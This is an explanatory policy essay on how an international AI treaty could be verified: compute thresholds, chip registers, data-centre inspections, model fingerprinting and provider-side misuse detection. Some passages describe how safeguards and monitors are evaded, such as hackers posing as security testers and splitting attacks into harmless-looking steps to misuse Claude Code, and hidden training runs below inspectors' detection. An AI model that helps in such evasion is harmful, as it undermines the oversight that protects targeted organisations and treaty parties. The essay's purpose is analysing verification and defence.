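The Montreal Protocol grew out of a framework convention, signed in Vienna in 1985, in which governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits. They added the limits in the protocol two years later. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is also a protocol, attached to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. This approach suits a technology that nobody can predict, because governments can add a protocol once they understand a new danger. But each protocol binds only the countries that accept it, and the country causing the danger may refuse.

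An AI treaty could put a ban by purpose in its main text, where it would seldom need revising, and the FLOP threshold in an annex that members could tighten by vote. This would address the problem of speed, but governments may not want it, because they would be agreeing in advance to limits they might later vote against, on an industry they consider vital.

### A small drone is a small drone

For military AI, Lamberth and Scharre suggest writing rules about things that other countries can see. A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a soldier steers, and an army can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. A drone's size, weight, range and payload are much harder to change. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple the software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited or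 banned whole classes of missiles, including those with ordinary explosives, because the other side could not easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

Rules could also cover visible behaviour. Countries might agree on how an uncrewed warship must act near other ships and how it should signal that it is about to use force. Lamberth and Scharre admit that a software update could change this behaviour overnight, and that outsiders could not see whether a government had given AI a part in launching nuclear weapons.

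Such a rule bans some harmless things along with the dangerous ones, and armies may refuse to give up weapons they find useful. It also does little to stop the poisoner. For generative AI, the closest equivalent to a drone's size is the large number of chips used in a training run. Lamberth and Scharre therefore recommend controls on computing, which they think would work best at the training stage, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

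### Settling the wording at the table

Some supporters of an AI treaty think it is too early to worry about wording. They argue that governments need a common goal before talks begin, and that negotiators usually work out the definitions along the way. Countries begin trade talks because they want more trade, and learn during the talks which industries the others insist on protecting. The nuclear powers wrote separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and missile numbers over several decades, without a complete plan at the start. Talks on a pandemic agreement began in 2021 without a common goal, and the supporters think the result contains hardly any firm commitments.

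Governments can start talking before they have a definition of AI, but the talks may then get stuck on one. Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, discuss what AI specialists can learn from nuclear agreements in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They warn that definitions and mechanics are "really annoying (and critical)", and write that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The two problems are connected, since a government that dislikes a limit can fight it by arguing about what the words mean.

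American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in 1972, when they agreed not to turn launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones but couldn't agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union didn't accept. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light missiles it replaced. Many Americans called this cheating, though the agreement didn't forbid it. The next agreement, in 1979, defined a heavy missile by its weight at launch and the weight it could carry, using the SS-19 as the dividing line.

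The term "training run" could cause the same trouble. A company might train a model in two halves, six months apart, or use more computing to refine an old model than it used to train it. It might also use one model to write the training data for another. The parties would have to decide whether to add together the computing used at each stage, and a developer just below the threshold would have good reason to want the stages counted separately.

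## What could inspectors check at data centres and AI companies?

If governments agree on what a training run is and how large one may be, each needs to know whether the others are keeping to the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that what a country declares is true and that it has left nothing out. The second task is harder because inspectors can check a declared data centre by going there, but no visit can prove that the country doesn't have another one elsewhere.

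### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the same two limits on training as the draft from If Anyone Builds It, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between the two limits, a developer would have to report it beforehand, let inspectors review its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, apart from exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The limits are low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, exceeded the upper one, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

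Anyone with a group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a declared site under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. It also fits the training limits. At 40% of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen chips do

16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that speed they need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years, because they assume less precise arithmetic and 50% use. By either estimate, the owner of a small undeclared cluster could pass the lower limit within weeks but would need two to five years to pass the upper one.

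To complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 290,000 chips, if each performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and therefore about 3.5 × 10²¹ over the 8.64 million seconds. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw about 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes. They also need a substation, heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph.

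| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 290,000 | 86 seconds | 2.4 hours | 100 days |

The difficult cases are in the middle of the table. A thousand chips can exceed the draft's upper limit in a month while using only about as much electricity as a few supermarkets. Large training runs are visible, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP also covers many smaller runs that are harder to detect.

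Measuring computation is even less help in monitoring how people use models. A model does roughly two operations per weight to produce each word or piece of a word. If it has 100 billion weights, a reply of 1,000 such pieces takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about half a second's work for one chip. The 10²² FLOP that a developer could use for training without telling anyone would be enough for 50 million of these replies. An inspector could therefore establish that nobody in a country was training a large model and still not know whether someone was asking an existing one how to poison a business partner.

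### From the chip factory to the data centre

Counting chips is the most straightforward of the proposed checks. Scher and colleagues would track each chip from the few factories that make the processors and their high-speed memory through packaging, sale and installation. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every country would hand over a register of its larger clusters, with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and would update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until someone certified that it had been destroyed.

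Taiwan and South Korea would have to admit inspectors to their chip factories, and each data centre's owner and host country would have to admit them to the site. If they agreed, inspections could start at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure none are removed. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites for much the same purpose.

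Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. Sales records would cover most of them, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and that estimate is too vague to reconcile with a register.

Some checks don't require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses three ways for an exporting country to find out whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. An official can ask for a live video tour of the data centre. The exporter can pick chips at random and ask the buyer to send them back at short notice, which is hard to do if the buyer has sold them on. Or a trusted server nearby can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

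Of the three, only video tours are reasonably well established. The timing method depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves which chip is answering. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the method's main security problem.

Export controls would be a sensible way to test these methods, because the seller can make them a condition of sale without a treaty. Export controls only let the seller check the buyer, though. The United States could ask a buyer in Malaysia to return a chip, but China couldn't ask the same of a data centre in Texas. A treaty would have to give China some way of checking chips that never leave the United States.

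### Sites nobody declared

A country that wanted to cheat would leave a data centre off its register. Scher and colleagues have drawn up a timetable for finding such data centres. Authorities would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 within ten days, and more than 100 within a hundred days. The smallest clusters covered would take until the second year. The timetable assumes that governments had already been preparing for months, and its figures are guesses.

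Other governments can use satellites to look for the largest sites without anyone's permission, by detecting the buildings, power lines and waste heat. Some ordinary factories use as much electricity as a big data centre, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters to check that they're still smelting aluminium. For smaller sites, investigators would depend on chip sales, electricity records and the people who install cooling systems, and for most of that they'd need help from the country they suspected.

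Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, none of which has to look unusual. Smaller clusters are also likely to matter as training methods improve.

A government could ask for a challenge inspection of a site that looked suspicious. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would receive more than 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A veto could still raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues point out that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

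### What the declared chips are doing

An inspector who walks between the racks can't see whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification that could settle such questions, three of which rely on equipment:

- **Security features in the chip.** The chip keeps a record of its own work in a form that its owner can't alter. This would give the clearest view of all, but many existing chips aren't secure enough. China would also have to trust a record kept by an American chip, and the United States one kept by a Chinese chip.
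- **Taps on the cables.** A device copies the data that passes between chips and checks it against what the operator declared. Both sides would examine the device's design before anyone installed it. It could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware around them.
- **Sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did in total. The operator's list of jobs has to add up to that total, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.

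Inspectors could use the sensors to account for a data centre's computing time. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 300,000 chip-days. At 40% use, one chip-day is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 29,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm jobs that used 290,000 chip-days, the remaining 10,000 are too few for such a run. But if 10,000 chip-days went unexplained every month, the total after three months would be just enough.

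Larger data centres need far more accurate records of their computing. In a data centre with 290,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up only a third of one per cent of a month's computing, and a power meter probably couldn't reveal it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up a third of the month's computing, which would be very hard to hide. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and this kind of accounting suits those projects much better than it suits the low limits in Scher and colleagues' draft.

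An alternative is to make forbidden training impractical. With present methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting groups of chips to the outside with slow cables. Customers would still get answers, and inspectors would need to check the cables but not anybody's code. Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), focuses on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't have to attach a device to every chip.

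Hardly any of this equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get round the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about verification as a whole. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they find that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

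Until the equipment exists, Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check adequately. This is a crude substitute, but inspectors could easily confirm that a machine is off. However, a company that had spent billions on the machines would fight the rule in court.

### Is this the model that passed the test?

A treaty might also require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The European Union, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own models, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports don't replace outside checks.

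An outside inspector has to know that the tested model is the one customers will get, which is fairly simple to check. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's file of weights, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The inspector compares the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in service.

Developers also want to stop inspectors from copying their models' weights, and inspectors want to keep their questions secret until the inspection. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed area that allows only software both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would keep out a determined government. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong also puts faith in cryptography, which can prove to an outsider that something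 happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

These techniques can prove that a particular file got a particular score, but not that a model with that score is safe, because the tests themselves are still poor. After the test, a developer can also change what the model does by connecting it to new tools, without changing the weights.

Much therefore depends on what the treaty asks inspectors to confirm. They cannot certify that a model is "safe", but they could certify that the model now in service has the same fingerprint as one that failed, in March, to explain how to make a nerve agent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, discusses how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. Shih and colleagues include both Chinese and Western researchers, which is encouraging, though they say that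 the methods vary in maturity and that governments and industry would have to help work out what both countries could accept.

### Asking the staff

Baker and colleagues' other three layers rely on people, and governments could use them almost immediately. Inspectors can interview engineers and compare their accounts, employees can report breaches, and intelligence agencies can keep gathering information.

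Defectors have exposed things that inspectors missed. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. United Nations inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years by then. Within weeks, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel went home the following February after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

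Scher and colleagues want to protect employees who report a breach. Their draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting, provide anonymous channels, and oblige countries to offer asylum to employees who report and their families. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for investigators to interview a good share of them. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, but an engineer's own government could sit in "to ensure no misconduct", which would probably discourage the engineer from confessing to anything.

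How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project with thousands of staff is hard to keep secret, but a small team inside a military base may be able to hide its work. The number of people who know may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing those systems to refuse to help break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

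### Evaluators with a pass to the building

Two American companies have recently let in outside evaluators without any treaty. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published that November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

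Inspectors already work on site in other industries. Scher and colleagues mention that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and their draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. METR's staff can learn things that a power meter could not measure, such as what engineers say about a model before its release.

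The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power, however, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and could decline to renew them. The evaluators also report on the companies' models and safety practices, and nobody has asked them to certify that a company has no undeclared chips. China's government probably wouldn't trust American non-profits that work inside American companies by invitation. The arrangements are still useful to treaty drafters, because they'll show whether outsiders can have access to a company's most valuable secrets for a year without leaking any.

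### What inspectors learn by accident

Governments have a stronger version of the same worry. Daley recounts how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A country won't accept limits unless it can see enough to know that its rival is complying. But the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the country might exploit in a later crisis or war. The two can reach an agreement only if some level of access is enough for the side inspecting and tolerable for the side being inspected.

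The fear that inspectors might spy has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had plenty to hide from the inspectors, but its complaint that there were spies among them was partly true.

Inspections reveal more unrelated information about some technologies than others. A missile silo stays in one place and its purpose is obvious. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one will also learn a good deal about the business that runs it. Daley places large data centres in between. They're big and easy to find, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency. To check on a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips there are, how they're connected and how busy they are. Those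 facts also show how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis.

The usual remedy is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but still has to satisfy them on the point at issue. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, lock away papers and log off computers. It may also let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of showing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

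Inspectors at a chemical plant can often gather evidence without seeing secrets, because the two are often in different places. They can take a sample from a pipe while a sheet covers the control panel. At a data centre, the evidence is in the computers, so logging them off to protect secrets would end the inspection. The host and the inspectors would need a machine they both trusted to read the records and report only whether the run had stayed below the limit. Daley calls this requirement "filterability", and wants the host to be able to check what the machine collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can be done against a hostile government.

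He also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose a Chinese data centre tells American officials each week how many hours its chips have worked in total. Each figure helps to show that no forbidden run took place, but a year of figures also shows when big projects started and how often the chips broke down. An AI system that combined them with satellite pictures and job advertisements might work out when the next Chinese model was due, and a better system might later learn more from the same figures. China might respond by reporting only once a quarter. The Americans would then be less certain and would ask for visits, which would worry China even more.

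Daley is right about the direction of this cycle, but it can sometimes be overcome. AI companies' technical secrets lose their value quickly, and a training method worth stealing this year may be common knowledge in two. Satellite monitoring doesn't need China's consent, so some improvements in monitoring will reassure Washington without giving Beijing anything new to refuse. The cycle is most dangerous at data centres that also do military work. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at these sites, though they admit other countries might think this unfair.

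### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union thought the inspectors would spy. It offered three inspections a year, while the United States held out for seven. In April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to Norman Cousins, a visiting American editor, that he had talked his colleagues into three because he understood that the Americans would accept it, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish.

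Science couldn't settle whether three inspections or seven were enough, because the answer depended on how many secret tests a country needed to gain a real advantage and on what it stood to lose if caught. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven. A country that needed only one test could have risked it under either number, but a country that needed a whole series would have been taking a serious risk.

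Opponents of a test ban exploited the uncertainty. A bomb shakes the ground less if it explodes in a large underground cavity, and opponents assumed that the Soviet Union could dig such cavities and keep them secret. Supporters replied that the digging would be difficult and might expose the cheating. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these debates, expects opponents of an AI treaty to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify compliance. Panda and McKeon's first lesson from nuclear verification is to avoid worst-case thinking.

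Governments have accepted arms treaties without being certain of detecting every breach. American officials defending the 1987 missile treaty asked whether they could detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond. The IAEA has a similar goal with specific numbers. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use. An AI treaty would need to specify how much computation, in FLOP, inspectors should be able to detect and within how many days.

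Daley proposes that scientists from both countries begin testing equipment together before their governments take up fixed positions. They would measure what each device can detect, how quickly it can detect it and what it leaks. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996 used much of their work. That work took two decades, which he accepts is too slow for AI.

The number of days matters because a model can be copied as soon as it exists. Daley writes that an alarm after that point provides "information, not a warning". A low limit can help even if inspectors can't enforce it to the hour. A developer with 290,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within an afternoon, before anyone noticed, but would need 100 days to reach 10²⁷. If the alarm came after two weeks, other governments would have nearly three months to get the chips switched off.

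## Could AI providers check their users for a treaty?

Meters and cameras at a data centre can show how much computing took place, but not what customers used it for. The provider can find out, because every request passes through its computers, and some providers already search requests for misuse. A treaty could oblige each party to make its providers check their users, much as governments require banks to check their customers. Inspectors would then deal only with the providers.

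### What the provider knows about a poisoner

Suppose the man who wants to poison his business partner pays for an account with an AI provider. The provider has his email address, card details, IP address and perhaps his phone number, along with his questions, the model's answers and any files he uploaded. It can also compare accounts. If fifty accounts opened on the same day with the same card all send nearly the same request, they probably belong to one person.

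The provider knows less about a user who reaches its model through another business. If someone asks a question in a gardening app built on the model, the provider sees the question and the app company's key (a code that lets a program use the model), but not who asked it. Criminals also steal keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from one victim. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports that customers in China still reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI barred the country.

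Some business customers pay for a service that doesn't keep their messages. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this had "real costs" with customers.

### From a flag to a ban

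Checking starts with classifiers, small AI systems that examine requests and answers as they pass and block the ones that look dangerous. Other tools search for suspicious patterns afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and close the accounts. They use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and they tell governments and other companies when they think it is relevant. Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The study left out cases with too little detail to analyse, so the total number of bans was higher.

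A provider can also study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. A model reduces each conversation to a few facts, such as its topic, and leaves out names. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title for each group. The system drops groups with too few people, and analysts see only the titles and sizes of the rest.

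A government could use such summaries to report how often people asked about pesticides without passing on anyone's words. But they are a poor way to find a poisoner, because a system that hides small groups to protect privacy also hides rare crimes. They work better for detecting large coordinated activity. For example, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that was producing spam.

### Ten thousand flags for one real case

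OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day. Suppose that one message in ten million is seriously harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless messages. Each day it would produce

2.5 billion × 1/10,000,000 × 99% ≈ 248 correct flags

and

2.5 billion × 0.1% ≈ 2.5 million false ones.

Only about one flag in 10,000 would be real. A reviewer who checked 500 flags a day would find a real case about once every 20 working days, and the provider would need 5,000 such reviewers. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time and now has 1.2 billion. If each user sends as many messages as before, they now send about 4.3 billion a day, which would produce about 4.3 million false flags, but the same proportion of flags would be real. To make even half of the flags real, the provider would have to cut its false alarms from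 one in a thousand harmless messages to one in ten million.

It helps a great deal to look at accounts instead of single messages. With 700 million users, 2.5 billion messages a day is 25 per user per week. Suppose the provider investigates an account only if the classifier flags at least three of its messages in a week. If false alarms strike at random, the chance of this for an ordinary user is about

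2,300 × 0.001³ ≈ 2.3 in a million,

where 2,300 is the number of ways to pick three messages out of 25. That makes about 1,600 innocent accounts a week. If the people behind the harmful messages send ten each per week, there are 175 of them, and the provider would catch nearly all. About one investigation in ten would then be justified.

A provider could also search only for a few severe harms, such as making nerve agents. Suppose one message in a hundred million is of this kind. Suppose also that a specialised classifier catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in a million, since few ordinary conversations resemble instructions for making sarin.

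| What the provider looks for | Real cases flagged per day | False flags per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful message | 248 | 2.5 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accounts with three flags in a week | 25 | 230 | 1 in 10 |
| Messages about a few severe harms | 23 | 2,500 | 1 in 110 |

These rates are invented, and the second row is too optimistic. A toxicologist's questions will all look suspicious for the same reason, so false flags won't be spread randomly among users. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a week would also have an 8% chance of getting three false flags each week. A poisoner who asks only one careful question would never be flagged three times.

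Anthropic's experience suggests that a 99% catch rate is realistic for a known trick but brings more false alarms. After researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When that happens, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. Programmers can tolerate this fairly often, but even a small fraction of these errors would be intolerable if each flag sent a report to the police.

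### What banks find out about their customers

Banks have worked under a similar system for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards on money laundering that more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. Under these standards, a bank must establish who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, which people ultimately own it. The bank must also watch for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer and report suspicious ones to a government office without warning the customer. Auditors visit governments and a sample of firms, but they don't inspect account holders.

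The results look poor, as far as anyone can measure them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably nearer 0.2%. American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol found in 2017 that investigators in the European Union followed up only about a tenth of such reports. These figures don't measure how much crime the checks deter, and old reports sometimes help police with current cases.

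Banks have reason to report too much, because a regulator may fine them for missing a criminal but not for reporting an honest customer. They also close the accounts of customers who would cost too much to check, such as charities that work in war zones. An AI provider that faced fines under a treaty might drop toxicologists and security researchers in the same way.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks by posing as consultants and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies, in more than 180 countries. They asked for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and firms in the United States did worse than firms in well-known tax havens. Treaty inspectors could test AI providers the same way, by opening accounts under false names, sending prepared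 requests and seeing how the providers respond. They wouldn't need to read anybody else's messages.

Banks have one big advantage over AI providers. A bank can compare a payment's amount and recipient with the customer's salary and usual habits, but an AI provider has no amount or recipient to check when a user asks a question about insecticide.

### Thirty targets and a ten-day investigation

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

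The hackers told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, making several requests a second at its peak. People mostly chose the targets and approved the important steps, which could take as little as two minutes.

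Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, and spent the next ten days investigating its extent. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. This supports the arithmetic, since the pattern of use revealed activity that was hidden in single messages. But Anthropic detected the campaign after some of the break-ins had already happened. It could also see only what the hackers did with its own model, so a more patient group that spread its work over several providers would have been harder to catch. A treaty could improve on this by requiring providers to warn one another.

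The case also weakens the idea that each government would police its own users. If Anthropic is right, these users were working for a government. The company's September 2026 report describes another such group, which it links to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to rewrite its malicious programs whenever security software detected them, until they passed unnoticed. Russia would be very unlikely to punish its own spies to comply with a treaty.

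### Everyone loses access at once

The US Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 restricted Anthropic's users by nationality. Three days earlier, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

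Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign national anywhere, including in its own San Francisco offices. Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with its new classifier.

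A government has great power over a provider on its own territory. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a single government letter led to its removal the same evening. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

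The order was also a very blunt way to stop foreign spies. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, went to court to overturn it. The spies may not have lost much, because when Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, it found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but other companies can check it on the publicly available models.

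A more selective order would require providers to know their users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check this, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). People would then have to show a passport to use a chatbot, and a spy could still use someone else's account.

Treaty drafters would have to decide whether remote access to a model counts as an export, a legal question that the letter also raised. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department treated such access as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not one. If an answer from an American model counts as an export to Kenya, the United States can require a licence for the Kenyan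 student's question. If it doesn't, a treaty that controls only exports would not cover most uses of AI.

### Asking where the customer has its headquarters

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with companies that rent chips, and there are far fewer of them than people who use chatbots. The United States already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China, as BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, reminded exporters in May. But such a company could rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country. BIS (2026) said when it announced the new rule that it wanted to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions this way.

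Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so

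12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That many chips, at 40% utilization, would take about 38 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

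Data centres, chip factories and exporters have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). They don't have to read what the customers are computing. Banks check their corporate customers in much the same way, and a treaty could plausibly require such ownership checks everywhere. These would have the same weakness as the banks' checks, because a Chinese developer could rent computing power through a front company in Singapore whose owner is hard to trace.

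The rule also has an exemption that depends on purpose. It doesn't cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Somebody therefore has to make sure that a customer who claims to be running a recommendation system isn't training a frontier model, and they can't do that by checking who owns the customer.

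The United States imposed the rule without asking the countries that host the data centres. It now also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. Under a treaty, the host countries would enforce the checks themselves. China would presumably want the same information about American companies that rent computers abroad.

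### Who else would read the messages?

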